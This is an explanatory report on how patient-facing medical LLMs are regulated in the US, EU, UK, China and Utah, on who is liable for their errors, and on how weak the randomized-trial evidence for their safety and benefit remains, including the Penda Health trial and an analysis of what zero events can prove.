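UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how a patient-facing LLM can get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software of this kind, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Patients talk or type to the app, which tells them how much insulin to take. The LLM handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan that the patient's clinician has set.

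UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records usability tests and software checks but no clinical study, and it doesn't mention a language model. Under the clearance, the company can make certain later changes, such as adding languages, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic. The clearance is good evidence that the FDA will accept an LLM as the conversational interface of a tightly limited device, but little evidence of how the agency would judge an LLM that made the medical decisions.

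In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. Its approach would rank each function by how strongly the function directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank as high risk. It adds that patient-facing functions may rank higher because patients cannot check the output. A function that sent everybody to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

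Many chatbots tell users to consult a doctor. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA thinks such a disclaimer may not make specific advice less directive. This is sensible, since a patient who has just read "this is probably a pulled muscle" may see no reason to make an appointment.

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not law, and it describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. It also leaves open which functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal guidance could take years.

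### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption. If the manufacturer intends software to help diagnose or treat individual patients, it is a device whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The European Commission proposed relaxing these rules in December 2025.

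A device that needs independent assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until August 2028. The device rules apply in the meantime.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. The test is again whether the software has a medical purpose, with no general exemption for tools used by professionals. Much software falls into class I, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance, though the regulator plans stricter classes. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, generative summarising is likely to make a product a medical device. By the same reasoning, the simplest version of Joan's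 chatbot could be a device in England but not in the US.

### What the clinic has to tell patients

No general US federal law requires a clinic to tell patients that they are talking to an AI. Several states require it, but in different situations.

| Law | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2025 | A notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, with instructions for reaching a human | No notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message |
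| California, since January 2026 | AI must not imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care | Concerns misleading titles and wording, not all use of AI |
| Texas, since January 2026 | Providers tell patients about AI used in their care, no later than the first day of treatment | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
| Utah, as amended in 2025 | Licensed professionals disclose AI in high-risk conversations, such as those giving personal medical advice | Narrower than Utah's original 2024 rule |
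| Illinois, since August 2025 | AI must not conduct therapy | Therapists may use it for administrative and some supporting work |

California's first law, Assembly Bill 3030, is the most specific about when the notice must appear. Letters and emails must carry it at the beginning, chats must display it throughout, and phone calls must include it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

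In California, Joan would therefore see a notice during her pre-visit chat and hear one on her automated follow-up call. She would see none on the AI-drafted reply about her stomach bug, because her doctor approved it. The exemption treats a reviewed message as the doctor's own. But the draft that left out the warning about her tablet would also have qualified, and Joan could not have known that a model wrote it. Putting a notice on every draft would be more open, but patients who see one on every message may stop reading it.

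California requires the same notice for the chat whether or not the AI suggests a diagnosis. Adding a diagnosis can matter in Texas, where a separate 2025 law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient and review the records the AI creates. This applies even if only the doctor sees the suggested diagnosis.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This covers Joan's chatbot but not a message her doctor sends after editing an AI draft, since she is not interacting with the model. Developers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, though systems already on the market received a short extension. The Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, so patients must also be told when one helps make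 a decision about them, but lawmakers postponed that duty to December 2027.

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't tell patients who is allowed to use their data. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers health providers, insurers and their contractors. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that many chatbots people choose themselves fall outside it. A patient's question about chest pain may therefore have legal protection in a clinic's app but little in a consumer app.

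### Who answers for an error

No published court decision appears to have settled who is liable when a clinic's patient-facing LLM injures a patient. Courts would have to apply older rules, which work better when a clinician makes the final decision.

In the US, a clinician is negligent if their care falls below what a reasonable colleague would have provided. A doctor who sends a flawed software-written draft has adopted it as their own, so blaming the software is unlikely to be a good defence. The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it bought a chatbot without checking it or ignored complaints.

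The developer's liability is less clear. Patients can sue the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, but US courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the consumer chatbot Character.AI proceed, and the parties later agreed to settle. FDA clearance would not necessarily protect a developer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue under state law over a device cleared through the 510(k) route.

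Suppose Joan's chatbot leaves out of its summary that she has stopped taking her water tablets. Her doctor still has a duty to ask about medicines, so a court would probably look first at the doctor and the hospital. If the chatbot suggests anxiety and the doctor accepts this without examining her, the doctor's legal position is worse, though the developer may share the blame. But if the chatbot tells Joan herself that she has anxiety and she cancels the appointment, no clinician has made a decision. Her claim would then be mainly against the hospital and the developer, and the law is least settled on this kind of claim.

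In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own advice. The decision does not bind courts hearing medical cases, but the same argument would probably fail for a hospital too.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is reasonable for faults in the model, which a family doctor cannot inspect, but weaker for faults that a hospital introduces, such as an out-of-date list of departments. The FDA can set duties for manufacturers, but it doesn't decide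 malpractice cases.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. In the UK, it is still unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own.

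### China's rules

The largest trials of reception and history-taking chatbots took place in China, which has a different test for what counts as a medical device. Under the medical products regulator's 2021 classification principles, much depends on whether the software processes data from medical devices, such as scans. Software that processes other information, including the complaints a patient describes, is generally not a device. On that wording, a chatbot like PreA could suggest diagnoses from a conversation without counting as a device, although the EU would put it in class IIa or higher. If it also interpreted scans to help with diagnosis and its algorithm was not yet well established, it would fall into class III, the strictest class.

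China is stricter about who may practise medicine. Its 2022 rules on internet care forbid AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment, and ban automatically generated prescriptions. The PreA trial's design fits these rules, since every patient went on to see a specialist. Since September 2025, public AI services have had to label the text they generate.

Chinese law gives an injured patient a fairly clear route to compensation. Under the Civil Code, the medical institution is liable when it or its staff are at fault. If a defective medical product causes the injury, the patient can claim from either the manufacturer or the institution, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer. It is still unsettled whether a chatbot that isn't legally a device counts as a medical product under this rule.

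### Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot of something China forbids, in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles prescription renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. A state can waive only its own laws, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the system is a device under federal law.

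The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, so the system has not yet been autonomous in the published results.

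Those results cover the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests.

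| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, physician disagrees | 65 |
| AI escalates to a physician | 280 |

Without the physician's check, about one request in 15 would have led to a renewal the physician did not support. Most of these may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as at most "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. They were also judging a recommendation the AI had already made, which may have raised the rate of agreement. The state has started an independent review.

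In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the state office examined whether to make the pilot conditional on the system having access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information that prescribers usually have. If Joan asked for more dapagliflozin while she was vomiting, the system would need to ask how she was to make a safe decision, since even a complete record might not mention an illness that began the day before.

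Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which addresses the concern about immediate danger but not the one about later phases. Members of the licensing boards also said the pilot had taken them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The office says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet because it plans to measure most outcomes in the later phases.

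## How strong the evidence of effect is

Others besides Utah are also using AI with patients before measuring most of the outcomes. Researchers have published thousands of studies of medical LLMs, but very few compared patients who used a tool with similar patients who did not, and hardly any of those checked whether the patients got better.

### How many trials there are

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to help sort the literature from January 2022 to September 2025 and found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine. About 77% relied on simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks. Of the 1,048 that used real patient data, only 19 were prospective randomized trials.

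*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the newest review of randomized trials across medicine, has a higher count of 74 reports of 73 trials published by 3 April 2026. Nearly all tested LLMs, and a third of the reports had appeared since the start of that year. The count includes 17 reports of trials with invented cases. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) counted 84 randomized trials among 11,628 publications up to June 2026, or 0.7%. Only 2.5% of all the publications, and 0.7% of those about safety guardrails, used any randomized, controlled or prospective design.

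Most trials are also small, with a median of 100 participants in Ko and colleagues' review. Suppose such a trial gives a tool to 50 patients and compares them with 50 others, and that one patient in ten normally has a bad outcome. Even if the tool prevented every bad outcome, the expected result would be five against none, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.056). A trial of this size can detect a clear difference in satisfaction but not a realistic effect on health.

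There is even less evidence within single specialties. KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) describes a review that found 14 randomized trials in digestive diseases worldwide, four published and ten still running. Most were single-centre trials. In eye care, *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management* covers 39 studies, which focused on the quality and readability of the AI's answers. They reported inconsistently on whether patients followed the advice or benefited in the long term.

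Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched for studies of LLMs in clinical use and found four eligible ones up to April 2025. Three were the SSPEC trial, a pilot of drafted replies to patients, and a study of extracting data from records. The fourth measured health outcomes in 244 people attending group therapy. Those who used a GPT-4 support tool dropped out less often and recovered more often than those who used standard worksheets. But the study was observational, and people who were already improving may have been more willing to use the tool. Only 19% were still using it by week six.

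More results are coming. *Topics and Characteristics of Registered Studies on LLMs* (2025) found 94 LLM studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, though not every registered study publishes its results.

Much of the evidence on quality comes from experts who score the models' answers. Yang and Ko reviewed 71 such studies in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Panels generally had five members or fewer, often from a single specialty, and many research teams wrote their own scoring rules. Having a small panel score more answers does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of doctors. If doctors' generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that choice alone gives the average score from three doctors a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points. When the same panel scores both groups being compared, differences in generosity cancel out, but a shared preference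 for long, polite answers does not.

### What the trials measured

The table compares the main randomized trials of LLM tools in or around clinical care. The last row is a trial of a clinician-facing tool at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Kenya (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

| Tool and setting | Comparison | Primary endpoint or main outcome | Blinding | Health or harm |
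|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSPEC, hospital reception, Shenzhen | Nurse alone | Patient satisfaction | Patients knew their group | Safety of answers only |
| PreA, two hospitals, western China | No chatbot | Consultation length, care coordination, ease of communication | Patients knew; doctors could tell from the report | No |
| P&P Care, 11 Chinese provinces | Same chatbot without lessons | Awareness of health needs | Reviewers did not know | Safety of answers only |
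| Google's visit-preparation chatbots, phone app | Plain chatbot | Feeling prepared; doctors' ratings | Chatbots looked alike; reviewing doctors did not know the design | Safety of conversations only |
| Pre-visit summaries, neurosurgery, Dresden | No summary | Patient's rating of the conversation | Patients knew | No |
| Answers before prostate surgery, Shanghai | Standard communication | Anxiety, doctor's workload | Doctors did not know | Anxiety |
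| RECTIFIER, heart-failure trial, Boston | Manual screening | Eligible patients found | Staff who phoned patients did not know | No |
| Cancer prescreening, 355 charts | Staff without AI | Accuracy | Staff knew | No |
| AI Consult, 16 clinics, Kenya | Same record system without AI | Treatment failure within 14 days | Patients and outcome assessors did not know | Both |

Of these trials, only the Kenyan one followed up with patients after they went home to find out whether their treatment had failed. In the Dresden trial and two of the Chinese ones, at least one main outcome was a rating by patients who knew whether they had used the tool. Those ratings are less reliable than the outcomes that were timed or counted.

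No two trials in the table tested the same tool, so none of the results has been repeated by another team. The trials' comparisons also differ too much to average their results. *SymptomAI*, the largest randomized study of a symptom chatbot, compared five chatbots with one another, not with ordinary care, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### The Penda Health trial

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda, an LLM called AI Consult read the officers' notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore. Patients never saw it. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who had learned from the tool would also apply that knowledge to patients in the control group.

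The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two doctors independently judged each reported case without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for clinic and officer. A value below 1 favours AI in the first two rows, and a value above 1 favours it in the others.

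| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two groups of officers saw patients at different clinics in different proportions. Officers with AI saw 1,088 patients at one clinic and 90 at another, while those without it saw 401 and 585 at the same two clinics, so the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result deserves more weight, but it is too uncertain to show whether AI reduced failures. The team also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI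 group and 29 in the other, which could matter because each group had only about 100 failures.

The trial was large enough to reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take over 30,000 patients, by a standard calculation with the same allowance for grouping patients by officer. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting an effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000. They write in the abstract that the assistance "was safe", but in the discussion they say, more accurately, that the trial could not establish equal safety or rule out rare harms.

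The most useful result for judging patient-facing tools is that experts clearly preferred the notes officers wrote with AI, but there was no measurable health benefit within two weeks. PreA produced fuller histories than doctors' notes did, but nobody checked whether patients were better off. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation improved when clinicians worked with LLMs, but 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors or similar inaccuracies by the studies' measures. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving.

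The effect in Kenya may have been weak partly because officers often did not act on the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Penda's clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.

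The result does not settle whether patient-facing tools improve health. A chatbot could help by getting a patient to mention a medicine they have stopped taking. AI Consult could not do this because it worked only with what the officer had typed.

### What zero events can prove

Schaekermann and Chen (February 2026) wrote in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that the Boston study of AMIE had given "strong indications of safety". Supervising physicians had not stopped any chats. How reassuring this is depends mainly on how many chats there were.

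If an event has a true rate *p* and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Sessions without an event | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 98 | 1 in 33 (3%) |
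| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If AMIE's true stop rate were 1 in 1,000 chats, a study of 98 patients would have a 91% chance of recording no stops (0.999⁹⁸). At that rate, a hospital with 200 chats a day would average one stop every five days.

Ruling out an event rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions without an event. At 20 minutes per session, a physician would need 1,000 hours to watch them all. A single event would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630, and researchers would then need roughly 4,700 sessions in total to rule out 1 in 1,000.

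These figures hold only if researchers notice every event. If follow-up detects only half of them, the upper limit doubles, so 98 event-free sessions are compatible with a rate of about 6%. A patient who goes to a different hospital after bad advice may never appear in the study's records. A supervisor's decision to stop a chat also differs from harm to a patient, which may only become apparent weeks later.

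Even 3,000 event-free sessions cannot show whether a chatbot is safer or more dangerous than usual care, because receptionists and doctors also miss emergencies. A fair comparison has to count their misses in the same way.

### Who the trials left out

Several studies left out the same groups of patients.

| Study | People it left out |
|---|---|
| AMIE | Known pregnancy, mental health complaints, a primary language other than English, no computer, more than one main complaint |
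| SSPEC | Under 20 or over 60, psychological disorders, drug abuse, trouble communicating |
| Google's visit preparation | People without the Android app, conversations about pregnancy |
| Penda | Patients needing emergency treatment, unable to consent because of impaired mental capacity or not reachable by phone |

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports that patients had to have an account in the clinic's online portal. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers doubled the payment for taking part from $25 to $50. The participants were therefore people with a computer, an online account and enough interest to join.

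Older people are also underrepresented in the evidence. SSPEC's age limit would have excluded Joan Pryce, who is 61. The Penda trial had no upper age limit, but only 136 of its 9,347 analysed patients were over 55. This matters because older patients have more history for a chatbot to collect, and more that it could miss. The PreA trial had better coverage of income and education, and it let caregivers take part, which matters for patients who cannot use a phone themselves.

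Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error with 0.2% of patients who would qualify for a trial and 2% of those who would not, and a fifth of a clinic's patients would not qualify. The clinic's overall error rate would be 0.56%, nearly three times the trial's rate, and 71% of the errors would affect patients the trial excluded. More trials with the same exclusions would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise, because they would still leave out the patients with the higher error rate.

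Some exclusions, such as AMIE's for mental health complaints, are reasonable in a first study. But a clinic that adopts the tool has to keep the same exclusions or collect new evidence. Restricting a chatbot to English-speaking patients with one complaint could also leave staff with the most complicated cases, so the average time saved in a trial may not apply to the whole clinic.

### Most of the models are already old

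PreA and P&P Care ran on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. AMIE and Google's visit-preparation chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5. Much stronger models exist now. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found this to be a general problem. Among randomized trials that named a model, the median age of the model at publication was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. In 62% of these trials, the developer had stopped updating the model family.

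They attribute the lag more to researchers choosing old models than to the time trials take, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. The evidence for this is weak. Only 22 such trials named a model, and the method appears to count a trial that names just a family, such as GPT-4, as using that family's latest release, so a slow trial that used an early version could look up to date. The 62% may also be too high, because the discontinued group includes trials that named only ChatGPT, a product that has run on many models. PreA's model was about seven months old when the trial began, so most of its age at publication in 2026 came from the time taken to do and publish the research.

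Findings about people and clinic routines are the most likely to apply to newer models. Even with a stronger model, some older patients will type slowly, some doctors will lack time to open emailed transcripts, and some patients will live far from a trial centre. General models will also still need to be given correct local information, such as the new address of a clinic that moved last week.

Error rates need to be measured again for newer models, because the share of missed emergencies, false statements and incomplete histories depends on the model and prompt. The old figures probably overstate the error rates of current models. Time savings are harder to predict, since a newer model might ask better questions but reply more slowly or write a longer report. A hospital could measure them cheaply by timing a few hundred visits.

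Automation bias also needs retesting, because it could get worse as models improve. Suppose an old model makes a dangerous error in 4% of answers and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, so 0.8% of answers reach patients with a dangerous error. If a new model makes such errors in only 1% of answers, but the reviewer trusts it more and misses four fifths of them, the rate is still 0.8%. A test of the model alone would show a fourfold reduction in dangerous errors, even though the rate reaching patients hadn't changed.

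Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial. Researchers would set rules for updates in advance and record which version each patient used. This would keep the trial current but would split the safety evidence between versions, as happened when the model changed in the AMIE study.

### Details missing from trial reports

To reuse a result, a hospital has to know exactly what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 reporting checklist, covers details such as the AI's version, inputs and errors. Ko and colleagues checked how well the 74 reports followed it.

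| Detail | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| What the AI produced | 95% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for not doing one | 36% |
| Version of the AI | 23% |
| How input was obtained and selected | 12% |
| How poor or missing input was handled | 0% |

A report passed an item only if it answered every applicable question under it, so a trial that named its model but didn't say whether the version had changed could fail. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a looser test and still found that only half of the randomized trials identified a version, though some of the others may have done so outside the abstract.

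The last row matters particularly for patient-facing tools, because poor input to a chatbot includes unclear answers such as "yes, the pill". If a report omits whether the chatbot asked again, readers cannot tell how well it would work for less articulate patients. Of the 38 reports on tools for patients or other laypeople, 6 fully explained how the output was meant to affect decisions or care, including any guidance on interpreting it. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians did so, although patients need that guidance more.

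Nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* mentions an earlier evaluation that found 10 citations among 65 trials of AI in general, and only three journals that required the checklist. Reports that cited it covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. Authors who cite a checklist may be more careful anyway, so requiring it might not raise coverage by the full 17 percentage points.

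A report could comply fully with CONSORT-AI and still describe an LLM tool poorly, because the checklist does not ask for the system prompt. Only 27% of the reports included one, although the prompt can matter, as it did in Google's visit-preparation trial. The checklist also omits settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o assessed four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures. Its accuracy fell from 100% at the lowest temperature to 89.4% at the highest. Two hospitals using the same version of a model with different settings could therefore get different results.

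### The Google and Included Health trial

Google and Included Health, a virtual-care company, plan a randomized trial comparing conversational AI with standard clinical practice among consenting patients from across the US. The trial would address two weaknesses of the Boston study, which had no comparison group and took place at a single clinic.

When Schaekermann and Chen announced the trial in February 2026, it still needed approval from an ethics board. In July, the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) described the trial's purpose as determining the effect of conversational AI in virtual care. Google has since said it has launched the study, but has not announced results.

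The announcement says the trial will provide evidence on the AI's helpfulness and safety but does not give a primary endpoint, sample size or follow-up period. These will determine how much the trial can show about health. If 2% of patients had a treatment failure, as in Kenya, the trial would need about 22,000 patients to detect a fall to 1.5%, even if patients were randomized individually. A smaller trial could still measure waiting times, satisfaction and doctors' workload.

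The announcement also does not say which model patients will use, or whether Google may replace it during the trial. Because the study takes place in virtual care, it will probably leave out people who cannot use a phone or computer for medical appointments.
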